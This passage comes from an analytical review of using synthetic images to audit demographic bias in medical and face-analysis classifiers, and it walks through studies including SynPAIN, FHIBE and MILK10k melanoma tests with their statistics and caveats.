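Watanabe and colleagues used their generator to make 81,600 images of melanoma, a skin cancer, with 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age group and skin type. They ran three publicly available classifiers on these images and on real ones from a collection called MILK10k. All the synthetic images show melanomas, so the test measures only the true positive rate, and a classifier that called every mole a melanoma would get a perfect score. The gaps between the best and worst subgroups, in percentage points, were:

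| Classifier | Sex, synthetic | Sex, real | Age, synthetic | Age, real | Skin type, synthetic | Skin type, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 1.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| MelaNet | 1.2 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 62.8 | 13.2 | 34.0 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |

Watanabe and colleagues call MelaNet the fairest classifier by sex and skin type, citing its gaps on synthetic images of 1.2 points by sex and 13.2 points by skin type. On real images, those gaps were 8.8 and 34.0 points. Eight of the nine synthetic gaps are smaller than the corresponding real ones, so an auditor who relied on the synthetic images would usually have underestimated the disparity.

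Some of the gaps measured on real images are probably too large because of chance. The three classifiers' scores on real type I skin are 11/16, 5/16 and 2/16, which suggests this subgroup had only 16 images or a small multiple of that. With 16 images, MelaNet's score would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Each synthetic skin type had 13,600 images.

Low detection rates can make a gap between groups look smaller. DeepGuide detected about 18% of real melanomas in women and 24% in men, but only about 5% and 6% of synthetic ones. The gap by sex therefore shrank from 6.2 percentage points to 1.1, although the rate for men was still 1.23 times the rate for women on synthetic images, compared with 1.34 times on real ones.

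The classifiers ranked the same on synthetic and real images for detection, but not for fairness. Across skin types, MelaNet detected the most melanomas and DeepGuide the fewest on both kinds of image. But DeepGuide had the smallest gap between skin types on synthetic images, while SkinLesionDensenet had the smallest on real ones. For age, SkinLesionDensenet had the smallest gap on synthetic images and DeepGuide had the smallest on real ones. A hospital that used the synthetic results to pick the classifier with the smallest gap would have picked the wrong one for both attributes.

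For each classifier, the ranking of men and women was the same on synthetic and real images. DeepGuide and MelaNet detected more melanomas in men, and SkinLesionDensenet detected more in women. This is stronger evidence than if all three had done better on the same sex, because badly drawn synthetic images of women's skin would have lowered all three classifiers' scores for women.

For skin type, no classifier had the same best or worst subgroup on the synthetic images as on the real ones. All three did worst on type IV in the synthetic images, but none did in the real ones. The most likely explanation is that something about the generated type IV images made them hard to classify. SkinLesionDensenet's skin-type gaps were similar in size, at 13.1 and 14.8 points, but they came from different subgroups.

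### A perfect ranking of seven patient groups

A stronger result comes from medical scans. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained a generator to produce slices of chest CT scans for a stated sex, age group and diagnosis. They then took a classifier that separates COVID-19 from normal scans, trained it five times on real data, and scored it on three test sets:

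- a reference set of 71,037 real slices from 746 patients
- a small set of 16,761 real slices from 187 other patients, standing in for what a hospital might have
- a synthetic set of 71,037 slices, which they generated five times

The ranking covered seven of the ten subgroups formed by two sexes and five age groups. Subgroups were ranked by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for both false positives and false negatives. Their order was the same on the synthetic set as on the reference set, a rank correlation of 1.00 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00). The small real set's correlation with the reference set was only 0.61. The synthetic set's correlation was equally high for recall (the true positive rate), but only 0.43 for a third measure.

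For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic set gave the more accurate score. It was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.183 for the small real set. For larger subgroups the real set was more accurate, off by 0.070 compared with 0.178 for the synthetic set. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest using synthetic images to find the subgroups that need attention, then measuring each with whichever set is more reliable for a subgroup of that size. They warn that the 1,500 cut-off applies only to their generator.

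The comparison favours the synthetic set because the generator was trained on data from many of the patients in the reference set. Ibrahim and colleagues divided 933 patients between the two real sets, after 644 of them had already contributed training data. About seven in ten reference patients had therefore contributed to the generator's training, while none of the reference patients were in the small real set. A hospital whose generator was not trained on data from its reference patients might see less agreement.

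The two rankings could also agree because both follow how common each group was in the training data. If a group is rare there, the classifier may handle its real scans badly and the generator may draw its scans badly, so the rankings could match even if the synthetic scores carried no information about the classifier. To rule this out, researchers could test a second classifier with different weaknesses and see whether the synthetic ranking changes along with the real one. The skin-lesion results for sex passed a small version of this test. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single classifier design and left comparisons between classifiers to future work.

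### How much a correlation over a few groups can prove

Spearman's rank correlation, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two neighbours out of seven swap places, ρ is 0.96. If two neighbours out of three swap, it is 0.5. The chance of a perfect match between two unrelated rankings depends heavily on n:

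| Items ranked | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 17% |
| 4 | 24 | 4% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.02% |

Luck is a poor explanation for the result across the seven CT groups, though a shared cause remains possible, but it could reasonably explain why three classifiers come in the same order twice. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation over two groups is even weaker evidence, since a straight line fits any two points. Ibrahim and colleagues report a correlation of 1.00 "across sex", which compares only two points.

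*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) reports "strong synthetic-to-real transfer" in face recognition, and the number of groups matters here too. The researchers generated 10,000 images, with 200 identities in each of five ethnic groups and ten variants of each identity, and tested three recognition models. The disparities on the synthetic images correlated with those on three real datasets at 0.89, 0.92 and 0.85.

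Reaj and colleagues don't publish the group scores on real faces or state how many points each correlation covers. One of the real datasets, RFW, has only four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), so it can't be matched to all five synthetic groups. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation of 0.89 or stronger, positive or negative, about 11% of the time with four points, and one of 0.85 or stronger about 7% of the time with five. The correlations are therefore weak support for using synthetic faces to predict real gaps. In the text, they also report gaps on synthetic faces of 6.3 points for the model ArcFace and 2.5 for AdaFace, but their published group scores imply 4.4 and 1.3, though AdaFace has the smaller gap either way.

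### Photographing people who agree to it

Instead of using synthetic people, researchers can recruit real ones, as Xiang and colleagues did at Sony AI for FHIBE, the dataset behind the person-detection results in the previous section. It shows 1,981 people, most of whom sent in photographs of themselves. The pictures were taken with 785 camera models in 16 types of scene. Participants stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face.

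Participants signed consent forms that explained how others would use their images and biometric data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony AI aims to replace any images they remove. An image generator painted over bystanders who had not consented, and staff checked every picture by hand. Of 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, only four mentioned consent, and their makers had withdrawn seven.

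Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test specialised models on eight tasks, such as face detection and pose estimation, and general models on questions about images. They confirmed several known biases and found others that earlier work had not documented. Models did worse on older people, and the general models made strongly stereotyped associations with people's pronouns and ancestry.

This approach is slow and costly. FHIBE took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), and Nature Asia reports that its makers found the work challenging and expensive. Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median participant who contributed images received 12 times that.

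Even so, many subgroups are tiny. Combining age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 subgroups with a median of nine images. At 80% accuracy, a score from nine images has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The geographical mix is also uneven, with 44.7% of images from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. Participants chose their own pictures, so the scenes differ between subgroups, and an auditor has to account for confounders that matched avatars avoid.

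### The charge of diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic faces can make a dataset look more representative without making it so, which they call "diversity-washing". In their view, much of the diversity in real faces comes from cultural practices that carry meaning for the people involved, and a generator can't supply these by producing more faces with the right labels. A company could answer a fair criticism of its test set by adding thousands of generated faces, then confidently deploy a face recognition system that still fails the people those faces are supposed to represent. Whitney and Norman became concerned about this while using synthetic faces in their own evaluation.

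Whitney and Norman also object on grounds of consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data, in cases that relied on the absence of consent. Synthetic data makes such a violation harder to trace, because the people whose photographs trained the generator don't appear in the final dataset. Those people lose one of their few ways to influence how companies use their data. Whitney and Norman are more favourable to synthetic data when its makers start from real data that people agreed to share.

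Supporters of synthetic data reply that the real datasets are often worse on consent. *Beyond Real Faces* lists 16 prominent collections of real faces used for training, ten of which are no longer available from their original makers. It argues that a generator also gives makers more direct control over demographic balance. DigiFace-1M, one of the synthetic datasets it covers, started from scans of 511 people who had consented, though its faces look unnatural. Watanabe and colleagues add that real collections lack images of some demographic groups. MILK10k has no melanoma images for many combinations of age, sex and skin type, so an auditor can't test those combinations without synthetic images.

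These replies are stronger for training than for testing. A developer who trains a model on synthetic faces can still test it on real ones, but if the test faces are synthetic too, the process wouldn't reveal failures on real people. *Beyond Real Faces* itself concludes that synthetic test sets aren't yet ready to replace the established real ones, because their makers haven't compared enough models on both. The diversity-washing charge is fair when a maker presents an even mix of generated faces as evidence that a system works for everyone, but much weaker when a team uses avatars to look for faults and then checks for those faults on real people.

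### Repeating the audit on a small real sample

The team in the example can run this check itself. Suppose it has already switched to the better design with 48 avatars. It then recruits 48 people with the same mix of gender and skin tone, pays them, and films each in ten of the same 60 scenes, rebuilt as closely as possible. It asks the same questions and marks the answers the same way.

If the model's output depends on a threshold, the team should set it on separate real data and use it for both the real and synthetic versions. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this instead of using the default threshold, the difference between the overall real and synthetic scores fell from 0.047 to 0.026. They advise against tuning the threshold on the synthetic images because that would hide part of the difference.

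The comparison should start with overall accuracy, which even a small sample measures fairly well. If clips of the same person have a correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the difference between avatars and people extends about 6 points either side. If a model is 95% accurate on avatars and 75% on people, the avatars were too easy a test, and its small gap between groups on avatars means little. Watanabe and colleagues similarly recommend checking that a classifier detects a reasonable share of synthetic cases before comparing subgroups, a check DeepGuide would have failed.

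Next, the team can compare the results scene by scene, which gives 60 points for a correlation instead of the four from the subgroups. If the scenes that are hard with avatars are also hard with people, the model is probably failing for similar reasons in both. If they aren't, a matching subgroup ranking could easily be a coincidence.

The gap between groups is the hardest part to check. With 48 avatars and 48 people, the 95% interval for the difference between the avatar gap and the real gap extends about 17 points either side of the estimate. If darker-skinned women trail lighter-skinned men by 8 points on avatars and by 3 points in real clips, the true gaps could be equal, or they could differ by 20 points. The team can narrow the interval by scanning its participants and building the avatars from the scans. Each person then appears in both versions of a scene, so many of the differences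 between individuals cancel out.

If the two versions clearly disagree, as they have in research on pain detection, the team should publish both and base any claim about real people on the real clips. The avatars can still help explain the disagreement. For example, the team could add the real clips' blur and uneven light to the rendered scenes, one at a time, and see which change brings the scores closer together.

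## A published audit step by step: pain detection on synthetic faces

People with severe dementia often can't say that they are in pain, so nursing staff have to judge it from their faces and behaviour. Software that detects pain could alert staff sooner, but researchers have few recordings to build or test it with. They can't ethically cause severe pain in a balanced sample of volunteers, and ethics rules often prevent them from reusing videos of patients. Researchers in Toronto and Regina therefore generated *SynPAIN*, a dataset of synthetic faces with and without expressions of pain, for less than $800. They used it to audit FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial movements, and a pain detector that some of them had helped to build.

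### The faces and their labels

The dataset contains 5,355 synthetic people with two portraits each, one neutral and one expressive. The expressive portrait shows pain for 2,736 of them and something else, such as talking or laughing, for the other 2,619. The researchers wrote prompts for five ethnic groups, two genders and two age groups (20 to 35, and 75 or over), and sent them to a commercial image generator, Ideogram 2.0. They then removed faulty images by eye.

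The composition is close to even, with 2,603 men, 2,752 women, and between 1,032 and 1,179 people in each ethnic group. However, 54.9% of the older people have a pain portrait, compared with 46.6% of the young people, and this difference affects some of the scores below.

The demographic labels came from the prompts. According to the *SynPAIN* project page, two raters checked a representative sample, recognised the intended gender, age group, ethnicity and expression in most of the faces, and agreed closely with each other. Two raters can catch faces that plainly contradict their prompts, but they can't show how a wider public would see them. VALID used a much larger panel and found that agreement about Middle Eastern avatars depended heavily on the rater's own background.

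Nobody in the portraits felt any pain, so the researchers checked the expressions with a clinical scale, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index. It runs from 0 to 16 and adds up the strength of certain facial movements:

pain index = lowered brow + (raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, whichever is stronger) + (wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, whichever is stronger) + closed eyes

FaceReader's average scores were 2.9 for neutral portraits, 4.3 for non-pain expressions and 6.7 for pain. The order is right, but the neutral average is suspiciously high. Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021) counted any score of 2 or more as pain in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, the study that introduced the pain detector. Either FaceReader's scores are too high or many of the neutral faces look slightly pained. Rezaei and colleagues also tried FaceReader on videos of real people but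 left out the results because it performed so poorly.

### Where FaceReader fails

FaceReader couldn't measure facial movements at all in 4.2% of the portraits. The failure rates were very uneven:

| Group | All portraits | Pain | Non-pain expression | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% | 29.9% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 7.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
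| White | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Black people appear in a fifth of the portraits but account for more than half of the failures. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The researchers attribute it to skin tone, although the generator may also have drawn Black faces with dimmer light or stronger expressions.

A more controlled experiment supports their explanation. In *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*, Raina, Monares and colleagues changed the skin colour of rendered male faces while keeping the face shape and muscle movements the same. A face detector sometimes missed the dark-skinned versions or misjudged where the face was, but made neither error on the light-skinned ones. The experiment used a different program and only 224 images, but it shows that skin colour alone can cause failures.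 After Raina and colleagues corrected the face positions by hand, a pain model's readings still changed with skin colour, but in no consistent direction.

FaceReader also failed on 6.59% of portraits of men and 2.00% of portraits of women. Among White people, it failed on only one portrait of a woman, and the published rates imply 19 failures for men. The odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups:

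odds ratio = (19 / 1,005) ÷ (1 / 1,039) ≈ 19.6

The numbers below the lines are the portraits that FaceReader could measure. The uncertainty is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/19 + 1/1,005 + 1/1 + 1/1,039) ≈ 1.03

This gives a 95% interval from 2.6 to 147. Nearly all of the width comes from the 1/1 term, which represents the single woman on whom FaceReader failed. A second failure among the women would have halved the ratio, and no failures would have made it infinite. The interval excludes 1, so FaceReader probably fails more often on the White men, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it fails three times as often or a hundred times as often.

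The failures also weaken the check on the expressions, because the average pain score leaves out about 167 of the 559 portraits of Black people in pain. If FaceReader fails most often on the strongest expressions, the remaining portraits make Black people's expressions look weaker than they are.

### A gender gap that real data barely showed

The pain detector compares a person's expressive portrait with their neutral one and estimates how much more pain the expressive one shows. Its developers trained it on videos of 25 people with shoulder injuries and 95 older adults, and 87 of these 120 were women.

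On *SynPAIN*, the detector's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random pain portrait above a random non-pain one) was 0.670 for men and 0.749 for women. The gap is 0.079, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.11 if every face is an independent observation.

Rezaei and colleagues had found little difference between men and women on real videos. The detector's frame-by-frame scores correlated with those of trained human annotators at 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women. *SynPAIN* suggests that its larger sample may have revealed a bias that the smaller one missed.

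That is possible, because the two correlations came from only 48 people with dementia. If the share of men was the same as in the whole group of older adults, about 11 of the 48 were men. With so few men, a large gap could easily go unnoticed.

The two results also use different measures. If a test has equal numbers of pain and non-pain faces, and the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.749 correspond roughly to correlations of 0.30 and 0.43. The detector does better on women in both tests, but by this conversion the synthetic gap is about three times as large as the real one.

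A larger synthetic sample can't show whether the generated images caused the extra gap. A better test would calculate AUROC separately for the men and women in the real videos, with intervals based on the number of people instead of frames.

### An age gap that changes direction

The detector's AUROC was higher for young faces (0.729) than for old ones (0.663), but two other measures were higher for old faces. Average precision, which summarises the share of flagged faces that show pain as the threshold varies, was 0.713 for young faces and 0.718 for old ones. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of pain faces found, was 0.681 for young faces and 0.707 for old ones.

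Both of these measures rise with the share of faces that show pain, which is higher in the older group. Labelling every face as in pain would give an F1 score of 0.636 for the young and 0.709 for the old, so the detector's 0.707 on older faces is no better than that. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of pain faces, so it gives the fairer comparison here, though it can hide differences in where each group's scores lie.

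### Using a second model to check difficulty

The researchers also trained new models of the same design on *SynPAIN* itself and tested them on faces held out from training. This provides a rough check on whether one group's images are harder than another's, because a model trained on plenty of young and old faces should do about equally well on both unless one group's expressions are harder to read.

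| Training data | Young | Old | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people (the original detector) | 0.729 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 0.749 |
| All synthetic groups | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Young synthetic faces only | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Old synthetic faces only | 0.707 | 0.643 | 0.676 | 0.731 |
| Synthetic men only | 0.661 | 0.657 | 0.574 | 0.666 |
| Synthetic women only | 0.798 | 0.711 | 0.750 | 0.771 |

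Training on all groups almost removed the gender gap but left an age gap of 0.063, about as large as the original detector's 0.066. Even the models trained only on old faces did better on young ones. These results suggest that the age gap comes from the images, while most of the gender gap comes from the original detector. This is an inference from the paper's tables that the researchers don't make themselves, and it has several weaknesses.

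All the models share a design. If that design handles wrinkles poorly, the models would do worse on old faces however good the images were, and on real older people too. The original detector's predictions did match human scores less well for healthy older adults (a correlation of 0.58) than for the shoulder patients (0.69). But the videos of older adults had poorer lighting and camera angles, which could also explain the difference.

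The models trained on synthetic faces may also have learned to handle quirks of the generator that confuse a model trained on real people. If so, men and women could get equal scores even if their images were not equally difficult for the original detector. Near-identical faces are more common among the women, so having such faces in both the training and test sets could also have raised the women's scores.

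The gender result also depends on the training data. The models scored lower on men than on women in every row of the table, by 0.003 to 0.092. The models trained only on men did worst on men, a surprising result that should be replicated. The models trained only on women scored 0.750 on men, better than those trained on everyone. A shortage of men in the original training data therefore doesn't obviously explain the detector's lower score on men.

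### Beards, weak expressions and lookalikes

Only the prompts for men described facial hair. A beard can hide movements around the mouth, and Rezaei and colleagues found that the mouth stood out among the parts of the face that influenced the original detector's output. According to Noldus' *FaceReader 10*, the manual for a later version of the program, very heavy facial hair may also hinder FaceReader's analysis. Beards could therefore have contributed to the lower scores and the higher failure rate for men.

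If beards are the cause, the size of the gap depends on how many men in the test have them, which varies widely in real photographs. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* found facial hair on 70% of the White men in one collection and 25% in another. In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), over 75% of images of Asian men were clean-shaven. An auditor could sort the synthetic men by the facial hair in their prompts and compare the clean-shaven ones with the women.

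The strength of the expressions is harder to check. Some prompts specified only a person "in pain", while others described a lowered brow or groaning, and the strength of the expression depended on the generator. If the generator produced milder expressions for older people, their pain would be harder for any model to detect, which would fit the age gap. Milder expressions on men are a less likely explanation for the gender gap, because they should also have lowered men's scores in the models trained on all groups.

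Members of the same laboratory later addressed this problem in *Pain in 3D* (Lin, Mehraban and colleagues, 2025). They point out that prompts can't target particular facial movements or guarantee a pain level. They built 2,500 three-dimensional faces and set each movement directly, so an auditor can compare groups at the same pain score. The dataset has 1,723 men and 777 women, and only 82 of its faces are Black, although the paper describes it as balanced.

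The groups in *SynPAIN* also differ in how varied their faces are. The researchers measured the similarity between faces within each group and counted pairs above 0.8 as near-duplicates. This threshold is strict because neutral and expressive portraits of the same person had a median similarity of only 0.72.

| Group | Near-duplicate pairs, women | Near-duplicate pairs, men |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 5.7% | 1.9% |
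| Middle Eastern | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| South Asian | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Black | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| White | 2.0% | 0.3% |

These percentages look small because they count pairs. The set has 531 East Asian women, so each has about 30 near-duplicates on average, compared with one or two for each White man. The scores for women are therefore based on fewer distinct faces than the totals suggest, and the interval for the gender gap should be wider than the one above.

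The researchers blame the generator for the lack of variety, but their prompts probably contributed. The prompts included 43 nationalities for White faces and only 9 for East Asian ones. That imbalance can't easily explain why women look more alike than men within each group. Facial hair may explain part of that difference, because face recognition software gives lower similarity scores to a bearded and a clean-shaven face than to two clean-shaven ones.

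East Asian faces also had the lowest AUROC (0.681) with the models trained on all groups. The researchers suggest that low variety makes it harder to learn general signs of pain from these faces. But with the original detector, East Asian faces had the second-highest score of the five groups, so their images aren't harder for every model.

### Which conclusions stand

The strongest finding is that FaceReader fails far more often on the Black faces in this dataset, especially when they show pain. The experiment by Raina and colleagues makes skin colour a credible cause. How often FaceReader fails on real Black patients is unknown.

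The pain detector is biased against men on these images, as claimed. The claim that smaller datasets couldn't have detected this bias is only partly supported. The test on real faces was too small to rule out a large gap, but nobody has shown that the detector is biased against real men. The evidence for bias against older people is weaker still, because models trained on thousands of older synthetic faces had almost the same gap.

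The conclusions about ethnicity need the most caution. The detector scored lowest on South Asian faces (0.667) and highest on Middle Eastern ones (0.721). An ordinary test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is above the 0.005 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for the ten possible pairs of groups. If the gap is real, harder images are unlikely to explain it, because the models trained on all groups did best on South Asian faces.

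The researchers call the detector's low score on older East Asian faces (0.623) unsurprising because its training data contained too few such people. But Rezaei and colleagues had no record of ethnicity for either training dataset, and the detector scored higher on young East Asian faces (0.779) than on any other young group.

Only one of the conclusions comes from a test on real people. Adding the 2,895 older synthetic faces to the detector's training data raised its average precision on videos of real older adults from 0.345 to 0.369 (p = 0.024). An earlier version of *SynPAIN* reports this in its abstract as a 7.0% improvement, which is relative to the starting score. AUROC barely changed overall, from 0.775 to 0.778 (p = 0.081), and fell from 0.787 to 0.778 for people with dementia. The test used 174,555 frames from only 95 people, so the p-value of 0.024 is too low if the calculations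 treated frames as independent. The synthetic faces probably contain some useful information about real pain, but better training results don't show that the gaps between synthetic groups exist among real patients.
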